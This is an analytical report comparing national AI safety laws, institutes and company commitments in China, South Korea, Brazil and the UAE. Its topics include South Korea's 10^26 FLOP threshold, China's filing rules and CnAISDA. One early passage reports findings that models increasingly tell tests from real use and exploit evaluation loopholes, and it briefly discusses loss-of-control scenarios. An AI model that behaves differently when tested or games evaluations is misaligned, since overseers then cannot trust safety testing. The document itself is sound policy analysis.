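# National AI safety institutions and frameworks in China, South Korea, Brazil and the UAE compared

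## Frontier AI risk and where the four countries start from

A country's AI safety framework consists of the laws, public bodies, guidelines and company promises it uses to try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. China, South Korea, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) combine these very differently. South Korea has a statute in force. China requires companies to submit generative AI services to the authorities before the public can use them, and it also has detailed voluntary frameworks. Brazil's bill is still in Congress. The UAE relies on company policy, state ownership and supply agreements with foreign firms.

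The common label "emerging economies" fits this group only loosely, since the International Monetary Fund counts South Korea as an advanced economy. For AI safety, whether a country makes highly capable models or buys them matters more, because a government has far more power over a developer at home than over one abroad.

### What frontier risk is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, including some that nobody designed it for. Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from such models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an agreed account of this risk. All four governments nominated people to the panel that advised on the report, though the panel endorses no particular policy.

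One worry is that a model able to describe pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions might help an untrained person make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025 several developers could not rule this out for their new models and released them with extra safeguards. Nobody knows how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still hinder such a person.

The use of AI in cyberattacks is better documented. Models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Defenders can also use AI to find and patch flaws, and Bengio and colleagues do not settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

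Loss of control, the most speculative of these dangers, refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Based on research published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testing before release could therefore miss a dangerous ability, which is a problem for any government whose safety policy relies on such testing.

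AI capabilities advanced in 2026. That year Anthropic, an American developer, built Claude Mythos. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, describes it as the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns.

Most AI law deals with biased decisions, misuse of personal data, and false or illegal content rather than frontier risk. These harms are often already happening, and a fairly weak model can cause them. Frontier risk depends on what a very capable model could do if misused or left unsupervised, so a regulator has to look for it before anyone has been hurt. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy and copyright in their 2025 edition but left them out in 2026 to focus more narrowly on frontier risk.

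A country can have a lot of AI policy but very little on frontier risk. The UAE government's broad *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024), for example, lists eight ethical principles, including fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, but none mentions weapons or loss of control.

The term "systemic risk" also causes confusion because its definition varies. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of AI spreading through a whole society, such as job losses. They note that the European Union's AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Brazil's bill instead defines it in terms of fundamental rights.

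### Rules, guidelines and promises

Governments and companies handle frontier risk with three kinds of instrument: binding rules, government guidelines and company commitments.

A binding rule is a law or regulation that the state enforces. It can force a company to run a test, file a report or hold back a product, because the state can fine a company that refuses or bar it from the market. Its reach is limited by geography. Brazilian officials could penalise a foreign company for what it sells in Brazil, but they would struggle to inspect a training run in California. Law also comes too late for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) once it has been released. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall such a model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Requiring a safety test by law also doesn't ensure that the test is good.

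Government guidelines set out what officials regard as good practice, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. They can still affect companies, since a regulator may use them to interpret a vaguely worded statute and a ministry can write them into its purchasing contracts. They are also quicker to revise than legislation, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months.

A company commitment is a developer's promise about its own conduct. It can apply in every country where the company operates and include technical detail that few legislatures would attempt. But the company usually decides whether it has kept the promise, and it can change the terms. Outsiders can embarrass a company that breaks its promise but can rarely force it to comply unless a separate law makes the promise binding.

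Most frontier AI risk management is still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but only a handful of jurisdictions that had begun to make parts of this practice a legal requirement. Brazil's bill currently imposes no obligations.

### Who builds and who buys

**China's** AI developers include the technology groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models) and Zhipu AI (now also known as Z.ai, maker of the GLM models). Most of them release their best models with open weights.

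By most measurements, Chinese companies trail the leading American ones by somewhat more than half a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Two of its nine benchmarks used problems that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months for late 2026.

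A small difference in score between the top American and Chinese models can correspond to a long time in development. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but that does not make its figure wrong. In Epoch's table, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, about 5% below the 152 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out ten days later. But OpenAI's o3 had already passed 144.6 in April, more than seven months before DeepSeek-V3.2 came out.

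The percentage gap also depends on the test. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the best Chinese model scored 47 on another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The Chinese model's score was more than a quarter lower.

Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models in months is more useful for safety policy, because it gives a rough date by which an ability that already causes alarm in an American model will appear in a Chinese one, quite possibly one that anyone can download. Qian's December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that people who think China has caught up often mistake ambitions in government documents for capabilities. The same caution applies to safety documents.

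**South Korea** also develops AI models, on a smaller scale. Its developers include Naver, Samsung Electronics and LG AI Research, and the state supports domestic models through its own programmes. Bengio and colleagues' 12 examples of general-purpose language systems include LG's EXAONE 4.0 and five Chinese systems, but the list is not a ranking. Epoch's and CAISI's estimates of the lag compare the United States with China, so they don't show how many months behind Korea is. Epoch's record does imply that a Korean company wanting the strongest model on the market has had to get it from an American supplier.

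**The UAE** has its own AI developers but depends on foreign partners for the most capable models. None of the 12 examples is Emirati. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon language models and publishes them as open source. G42, also in Abu Dhabi, is an AI and cloud computing company in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 (Stickings, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*). The UAE government also names AI71, which sells AI applications, and MGX, which invests in infrastructure and chips.

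**Brazil** mostly imports its AI. It has small developers, such as Maritaca AI, whose Sabiá models specialise in Portuguese, but no company that competes at the frontier. A Brazilian rule on frontier risk would therefore apply almost entirely to foreign companies.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies from three of the four countries have made the same public promise about frontier risk. They were among the 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, on the opening day of an AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul. AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

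The central promise was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come;
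- say in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying the model at all;
- give people inside the company responsibility and resources for all this;
- report publicly on how it carries out the commitments, and share more sensitive detail with trusted actors such as its home government.

Further pledges covered current good practice, such as having people attack a model to expose its weaknesses and protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

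This promise is fairly demanding, particularly the part about not building a model whose risks the company cannot bring below the threshold. But the company sets the threshold itself, and governments have a say in it only "as appropriate". Signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain why, and the text provides for no inspector or penalty.

The UK government's press release lists 16 original signatories. Naver and Samsung Electronics signed from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and TII from the UAE. The UK government added more organisations in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes two more Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, among the companies that have agreed. No Brazilian company is among the original 16 or on METR's list.

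DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent are not among the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, they and 14 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of commitments. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that its terms closely mirror the Seoul ones. They also judged, in October 2025, that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had yet fulfilled them. Naver and G42 have published frameworks, but METR's list had none from TII at the end of 2025.

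The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition excludes a developer six months behind the leaders, and so perhaps every developer in the four countries. The signatories are very unlikely to have meant this, because on Epoch's measure none of the five companies from China, South Korea and the UAE had a frontier model when they signed, and their pledges would have covered none of their models at the time. But a company could use the wording to avoid its commitments, and any government that defines the models it regulates by comparison with the current best will have the same problem.

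## Which AI models each country's rules cover

South Korea's AI Basic Act partly shares the weakness of the Seoul definition, because one of its criteria for regulating a model is that it uses cutting-edge technology. But the act also sets a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used to train the model. The other three countries have no such threshold. China regulates generative AI that a company offers to the public, whatever its size. Brazil's bill would regulate models according to their possible effects on fundamental rights. The UAE has no general AI law, so companies there set their own thresholds.

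### South Korea's three conditions

The AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree, a presidential order that supplies the details, took effect on 22 January 2026. They place safety duties on what the government calls high-performance AI. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, set out the conditions in comments it sent to the Ministry of Science and ICT in August 2026. A model must meet all three:

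- its cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- its developer uses cutting-edge AI technology to build and run it;
- it risks having a broad and serious impact on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Andrew Eichen, who analysed the final decree and the ministry's guidelines, also concludes that all three must apply. The law firm Baker Botts had read the draft rules more broadly, as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP or systems that officials otherwise designate as frontier or high-risk. That would have let the ministry cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power. Under the final rules, these duties don't apply to a model below 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous it is.

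The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training. Some English summaries, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, instead give it as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

Korean officials chose the 10^26 threshold with American practice in mind. The European Union's threshold for general-purpose models is ten times lower. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concluded that very few models would ever meet the Korean threshold, but that seems too strong a claim about future models, since developers have kept increasing the size of their largest training runs.

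According to the law firm Cooley, the Act applies to foreign systems that affect users or markets in South Korea, with an exception for national security. It may not apply to a model used only within the company that made it. Eichen describes a developer under the Act as an entity that develops and provides AI, and the rules for companies that use AI exclude internal experiments and testing. A company that trained a very large model and let only its own researchers use it would therefore probably have no safety duties until it offered the model to someone else.

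High-impact AI is a separate category, though a system can belong to both. It depends on the area where people use the AI, such as energy, health care, hiring or lending, so a fairly weak model can qualify. In January 2026 the ministry said that only vehicles at level 4 of driving automation or above came close to qualifying, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*. It also estimated that the Act as a whole, including its labelling rules, applied to about 1,800 of the country's roughly 2,500 AI companies. Ten months later, critics still found it unclear who had which duties, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

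### How much computation 10^26 is

A rough formula gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction. The formula uses active parameters because many recent models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token.

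A model with 50 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens uses 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, which is 6% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. With the same data, a model would need about 830 billion active parameters to reach the threshold.

The table applies the formula to parameter and token counts that developers have published. It leaves out any further training after the main run.

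| Model | Origin | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | UAE, 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China, 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Kimi K2 | China, 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | South Korea, 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 2.7% |
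| Llama 3.1 405B | United States, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |

Newer models may have used more training compute. *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, lists the models that four teams in a South Korean government programme built in the first half of 2026: Motif-3, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2 250B. Even if Solar Open2 250B has 250 billion parameters, as its name suggests, and uses all of them for every token, it would need about 67 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than four times as many as Llama 3.1 405B. South Korean developers' models are therefore very probably below the threshold for now.

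Some of the largest American training runs have probably passed the Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2024, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a cluster of 100,000 would pass 10^26 in about 29 days. Elon Musk's company xAI announced a cluster of that size in 2024, and Epoch AI has estimated that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025, took several times 10^26 FLOP. These are outside estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong for both models to fall below the threshold.

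### Whether any model qualifies

On 20 January 2026, Kim Kyeong-man, the head of the ministry's AI policy office, told reporters that no AI in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). After the Act took effect, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung described the safety clause as preparation for a sudden arrival of superintelligence, and said that no superintelligent AI with cumulative compute of around 10^26 existed yet, according to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026).

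If Ryu meant that no model had reached 10^26 FLOP, Epoch's estimates contradict him. If he meant that no model was superintelligent, he was probably right, but superintelligence isn't one of the three conditions.

Kim's statement is easier to defend, because a model can exceed the compute threshold and still fail another condition. By January 2026, Grok 4 was half a year old and perhaps no longer cutting-edge. But it is harder to see how every model above 10^26 FLOP could have failed the risk condition, given developers' own concerns in 2025 about biological and chemical weapons. Kim also had a reason to read the conditions narrowly, since he was trying to reassure companies that feared over-regulation. Both officials spoke before Claude Mythos was released, so neither statement settles whether later models qualify.

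The risk condition is open to interpretation. In its comments on the rules for reporting accidents, BSA points out that fundamental rights in South Korea's constitution include equality, privacy, free expression, property and the choice of an occupation. On a broad reading, almost any widely used chatbot puts one of these rights at risk. On the ministry's reading in January, no model in the world met all three conditions. Developers can't predict which reading an official will adopt, so this condition is harder for them to check than the amount of compute they used.

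### Counting modified models

The ministry has also drafted a notice on how companies should carry out the safety duties, including how they should count compute. It was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA asked the ministry to postpone it. Under the draft, companies would count all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), but could leave out computation that did not materially improve the model's performance.

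BSA complained that the draft doesn't define a material contribution. The vagueness could burden developers, but it could also help them, because a company slightly above 10^26 FLOP might subtract the compute used in failed experiments and fall just below it.

The draft also shifts responsibility to any company whose substantial changes turn an uncovered model into a covered one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a customer fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the model meets the other two conditions, all the safety duties fall on the customer and none on the original developer. The customer must even assess risks from the original training, which it never saw. BSA objects that this puts the whole burden on the party that knows least about how the model was made, and asks the ministry to limit the customer's duties to the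 risks its own changes create.

That seems a fair request, though the case should be rare, because the customer in this example would use nearly as much computation for fine-tuning as DeepSeek used for the main training run of DeepSeek-V3. Companies that change what a covered model does may be more common. Eichen lists several changes that can make a downstream company responsible, including fine-tuning that alters the model's risks and connecting the model to a high-impact system.

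BSA also wants the ministry to clarify whether the duties apply to models or to systems. One language model can be used in hundreds of applications, such as translation tools and chatbots, and each might need its own risk assessment if the duties applied to systems. BSA argues that the duties should apply to the model because the threshold measures training.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

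The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, wants South Korea to drop the threshold. Its critique of the Act and the draft decree, *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), argues that compute measures the resources used to build a model rather than the effects of using it. Different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold that covers large language models may miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Fine-tuning can also make a model much more capable with little extra compute, and any fixed number goes out of date as chips and training methods improve.

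The complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless systems mostly doesn't apply to the final Korean rules, because a harmless model above 10^26 FLOP would not meet the risk condition. The complaint that the threshold misses capable models is much stronger, and there are at least two further ways for such a model to stay below it.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities without repeating most of the computation. If a developer trained the 50-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on answers from a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the smaller model's training run would still come to 6% of the threshold. The draft notice counts data preparation, which might include the compute used to generate those answers. Adding the compute used to train the larger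 model would be a stretch, particularly if another company had trained it.

The other is computation at the time of use. A model often does better on a hard problem when it can reason at length, or make many attempts and keep the best. Users can add this computation after release, and none of it counts towards the training total. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have very different abilities, depending on how much computing power their users can afford.

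Even so, training compute has practical advantages that are hard to replace. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run. Dangerous abilities appear only in tests, so someone must first choose which models to test. Compute is a reasonable first guide for that choice, because within one generation of language models, those trained with far more compute are usually more capable.

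ITIF proposes that South Korea's AI safety institute instead test models after deployment, track incidents and publish its findings. This would help with failures that appear only in real use, such as when a hospital uses a model that looked safe in the laboratory. It would do much less about frontier risk, because testing an open-weight model after release is too late.

Compute works better as one criterion for regulating a model than as the only criterion. South Korea could keep its threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also let the ministry designate smaller models that tests show are dangerous. The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a similar power. South Korea may change its approach, because the ministry set up a study group in March 2026 to improve South Korea's Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure.

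### China: services for the public

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023). Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. The Measures set no minimum level of compute or capability, so they cover even a simple chatbot running on a tiny model if it is offered to the public there.

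Article 2 also exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A draft from April 2023 had no such exemption. It leaves out three kinds of activity that matter for frontier risk:

- **Internal use.** A developer can train a very capable model and put it to work on its own research or software without triggering the Measures.
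- **Research.** A laboratory can run experiments on dangerous abilities, or create them by accident, as long as it doesn't turn the model into a public service.
- **Export.** A service that a Chinese company offers only to foreign customers has no mainland public.

The Measures regulate services, and an open-weight model isn't obviously a service, because people download its parameters and run it on their own computers. A developer such as DeepSeek has duties under the Measures because it also offers a chatbot in China, but the Measures don't apply to the same model running on a computer in Brazil.

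Article 17 requires filing only for public services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society. In filing, a provider submits its service and a safety assessment to the authorities before release. The wording of the article mainly reflects concern about political and social influence. A general chatbot will usually meet the test, so its developer has to file, but for reasons largely unrelated to the model's ability to write malicious code.

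China's trigger therefore covers many weak models that South Korea's does not. It also covers strong models trained with well under 10^26 FLOP, if their developers want customers in China. Neither country's trigger clearly applies to a powerful model that a company uses only internally, even though such a model can also escape human control or steal data.

### Brazil: effects on fundamental rights

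Brazil's AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, has no compute threshold either. The Senate passed its version in December 2024, and Congress can still change it. That version defines general-purpose AI systems broadly enough that even a modest language model would fit. The system must be built on a model trained with large-scale data and be able to perform a wide variety of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically developed for.

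The Senate's text defines the narrower category, systemic risk, as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose or generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. This is close to the third Korean condition and vague in the same way, but it has no compute test. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens the right to life, so it would probably count. A popular chatbot that discriminates against job applicants might also count, even if it is far too weak to pose a frontier risk.

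Because Brazil's definition has no compute threshold, it doesn't go out of date as training methods improve, and it could cover a distilled model trained with well under 10^26 FLOP. However, developers can't tell in advance whether their models qualify. Most of these developers are foreign, so a Brazilian regulator would often have to judge a model's risks from what the company chose to disclose.

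The bill also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. This spares universities and start-ups paperwork for experiments. But like China's exemption, it leaves out training and early testing, the stages at which a developer could still decide not to release a dangerous model. The Senate's text also excludes systems used only for national defence, and those that people use privately for non-commercial purposes.

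### The UAE: thresholds that companies choose

The UAE has no general AI law that defines a class of models subject to safety duties, but it has some narrower rules. Since 2023, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own civil and commercial law, has regulated autonomous systems that process personal data. These rules apply when a system processes personal data, regardless of how dangerous the model is.

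Companies set the thresholds that do address frontier risk. G42's framework, for example, bases them on what a model can do in biology and cyberattacks. In principle this is better than measuring compute, because it would also cover a small model with dangerous abilities. But G42's promises don't bind any other developer in the UAE.

Foreign law can fill a little of this gap. An Emirati company that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and offered it to users in South Korea could owe safety duties to the ministry in Seoul if the model also met the other two Korean conditions.

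## State bodies that test and advise on advanced AI

Applying rules that depend on a model's capabilities requires someone who can assess those capabilities. Several governments have given this job to an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that studies and tests advanced AI models for safety. South Korea opened one in November 2024. China has a network of existing institutions that describes itself as the Chinese equivalent. In early 2025, Brazil had only a proposal for an institute, and the UAE was not among the countries known to have one.

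Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The British institute, a useful yardstick for the others, tests whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, among other things. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts the institute's budget at £50 million a year (about $68 million) and its staff at more than 100.

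Few institutes can force a company to hand over a model. In a 2025 report, *An AI Safety and Opportunities Institute for Brazil*, the Brazilian think tank CEBRI and ITS Rio, a technology research institute in Rio de Janeiro, surveyed eight early institutes and listed a lack of regulatory powers among their common features. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the AI Act.

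Most institutes therefore get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees or a regulator orders the developer to provide it. Developers have more reason to agree when their own government asks. South Korea and China can ask domestic companies, while Brazil would mostly have to ask foreign ones.

### South Korea's AI Safety Institute

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the South Korean institute at a research centre in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research organisation, hosts it. CEBRI reproduces an October 2024 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. It shows that, shortly before the launch, the ministry planned to hire at least 30 people and spend 10 to 20 billion won a year ($7.2–14.4 million) from 2025, though the budget was still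 pending. If approved in full, that budget would be about a tenth to a fifth of the British institute's.

The institute leads a consortium of companies, universities and research organisations. Its tasks include developing ways to assess risk, helping to write safety requirements, training specialists and working with other countries towards common standards. CEBRI also reports that the first director described the institute as a collaborative organisation rather than a regulator, meant to reduce the risks that make Korean AI companies less competitive abroad.

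Developers are more likely to show an unfinished model to an institute that can't fine them, and they may get useful advice while there is still time to fix a problem. But an institute that sees its job as helping Korean companies compete also has a reason to withhold bad results, so it matters a lot whether it publishes its findings, as ITIF has urged it to do.

CEBRI lists the AI Basic Act as the institute's founding law, but the Act gave a legal footing to a body the ministry had already created. The National Assembly passed the Act in December 2024, a month after the institute's launch, and it took effect in January 2026.

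That footing doesn't make the institute a regulator. The Act's safety duties fall on developers of high-performance AI, and the ministry said in January 2026 that no model in the world belonged to that class. For now, the institute probably needs a developer's consent to see a model before release. Korean developers have good reason to consent, particularly those building models in the government's programme. American developers have less reason to do so, although their models are the most likely to pose a frontier risk.

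### The international network

South Korea can partly make up for this by working with the institutes in the countries where the leading developers operate. It was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the other founders as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members cooperate on technical research, model evaluations and standards.

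Membership gives the Korean institute access to better testing methods and contact with colleagues who sometimes see American models early. It doesn't entitle Korean officials to the same early access.

The network also relied heavily on the United States, its first chair. The US government had pledged $11 million, but Singer and colleagues report that $3.8 million of this was to come through USAID, the American development agency, which the Trump administration largely dismantled in 2025. The American institute's founding director resigned soon after Trump took office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI but kept many of its functions.

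China, Brazil and the UAE were not among the founders. DigiChina reports several theories about China's absence: that Chinese officials had been too slow to set up an institute, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, and that officials in Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. It concludes that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason.

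The list of founders makes that explanation less convincing. The October 2024 comparison in CEBRI's report shows no institute for Australia, France or Kenya, yet all three became founding members a month later. Brazil and the UAE could also have joined without first creating an institute. In China's case, politics probably mattered more than the lack of an institute, though individual Chinese experts did attend some of the San Francisco meetings.

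### China's network of institutions

In February 2025 China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, groups the eight founding members by type:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
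- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Think tanks affiliated with the government:** CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and CCID, the China Center for Information Industry Development.

CCID is a surprising member, because it works mainly on industrial development and has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for several industry associations. It may also be there to represent economic development interests alongside the safety researchers.

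In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. In October the same three researchers, writing as Elmgren and colleagues, found that it still had no dedicated staff or budget.

CnAISDA's relationship with the state was also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who speaks for CnAISDA in public, said it had government support. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed this. But such support can mean anything from permission to funding, and CnAISDA had no obvious parent ministry.

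China probably chose a network because several groups wanted the role. During 2024, rival organisations in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national institute. A coalition let the government avoid choosing between them. CnAISDA still left out the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models, even though the institute's director, Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's leading figures. Canada and France also spread the work across existing institutions, so the structure alone doesn't show that China is less serious about AI safety.

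Some of the people involved have worried about extreme risks for years. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would face elimination if it did nothing about AI. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in *Science* that year on managing extreme AI risks.

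CnAISDA's stated aims also go well beyond censorship and consumer protection. At its launch, it called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

Stopping the spread of dangerous models is hard to reconcile with the open-weight releases that most leading Chinese developers favour. Fu defended these releases in a newspaper article around the time of the launch, disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to detect. Her argument is reasonable for ordinary software flaws, which a developer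 can patch, but much weaker for a model that can help make a weapon, because nobody can recall the copies once someone has found the problem.

### Whether CnAISDA does more than represent China abroad

Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions about AI. The evidence at the time was strong, since CnAISDA had launched in Paris with a website that most Chinese citizens couldn't read, and it had nobody to run tests. Some observers had expected a Chinese institute that would test frontier models, because the Communist Party's leadership had called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety.

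CnAISDA was more active at home that summer. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it hosted panels with foreign experts on subjects such as how countries could verify compliance with an AI agreement. Chinese companies also renewed, under CnAISDA's name, the domestic safety commitments they had made in December 2024, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. The renewal was CnAISDA's clearest attempt to influence Chinese developers, but the commitments were voluntary, and DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, didn't sign the new one.

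A year later, at the same conference, CnAISDA organised a closed-door workshop on how to test frontier models and set safety standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes the event. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a scale for rating how well developed an organisation's safety practices are. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from the United States, Britain and South Korea.

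The 2026 programme was more technical than the 2025 panels, which counts against the view that CnAISDA is purely diplomatic. But the speakers presented work from their own institutions, much of the audience came from abroad, and the institute's account still describes CnAISDA as representing China in dealings with foreign safety institutes. Singer and colleagues' judgement therefore seems broadly right, though CnAISDA has also become a place where its members compare their methods.

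Member institutions, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI, carry out the testing. Some tests cover content that the Chinese government objects to, and others cover dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and BAAI has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its weaknesses. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear.

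CnAISDA has no known power to obtain a model before release. Its members can test an open-weight model without permission once it is publicly available, but testing it earlier would require the developer's cooperation or an order from a regulator. Officials do receive a safety assessment before a public launch under China's filing procedure, but regulators run that procedure, which dates from 2023, before CnAISDA existed.

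### The dialogue between the United States and China

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues saw little prospect of American officials working with CnAISDA. Some in Washington feared that technical cooperation would help China build more dangerous systems. This fear has some basis, because a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons reveals which steps are hard and what a useful answer looks like. In March 2025 the US government had also put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from transferring technology to those listed. The listing makes researchers cautious even about non-commercial contact, which it doesn't forbid.

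Relations between China and the US on AI improved during 2026. In July the two governments were preparing their first AI talks under President Trump, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). By 21 September their officials had discussed AI during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) used diplomatic language to describe the exchanges, calling them "candid, in-depth and constructive".

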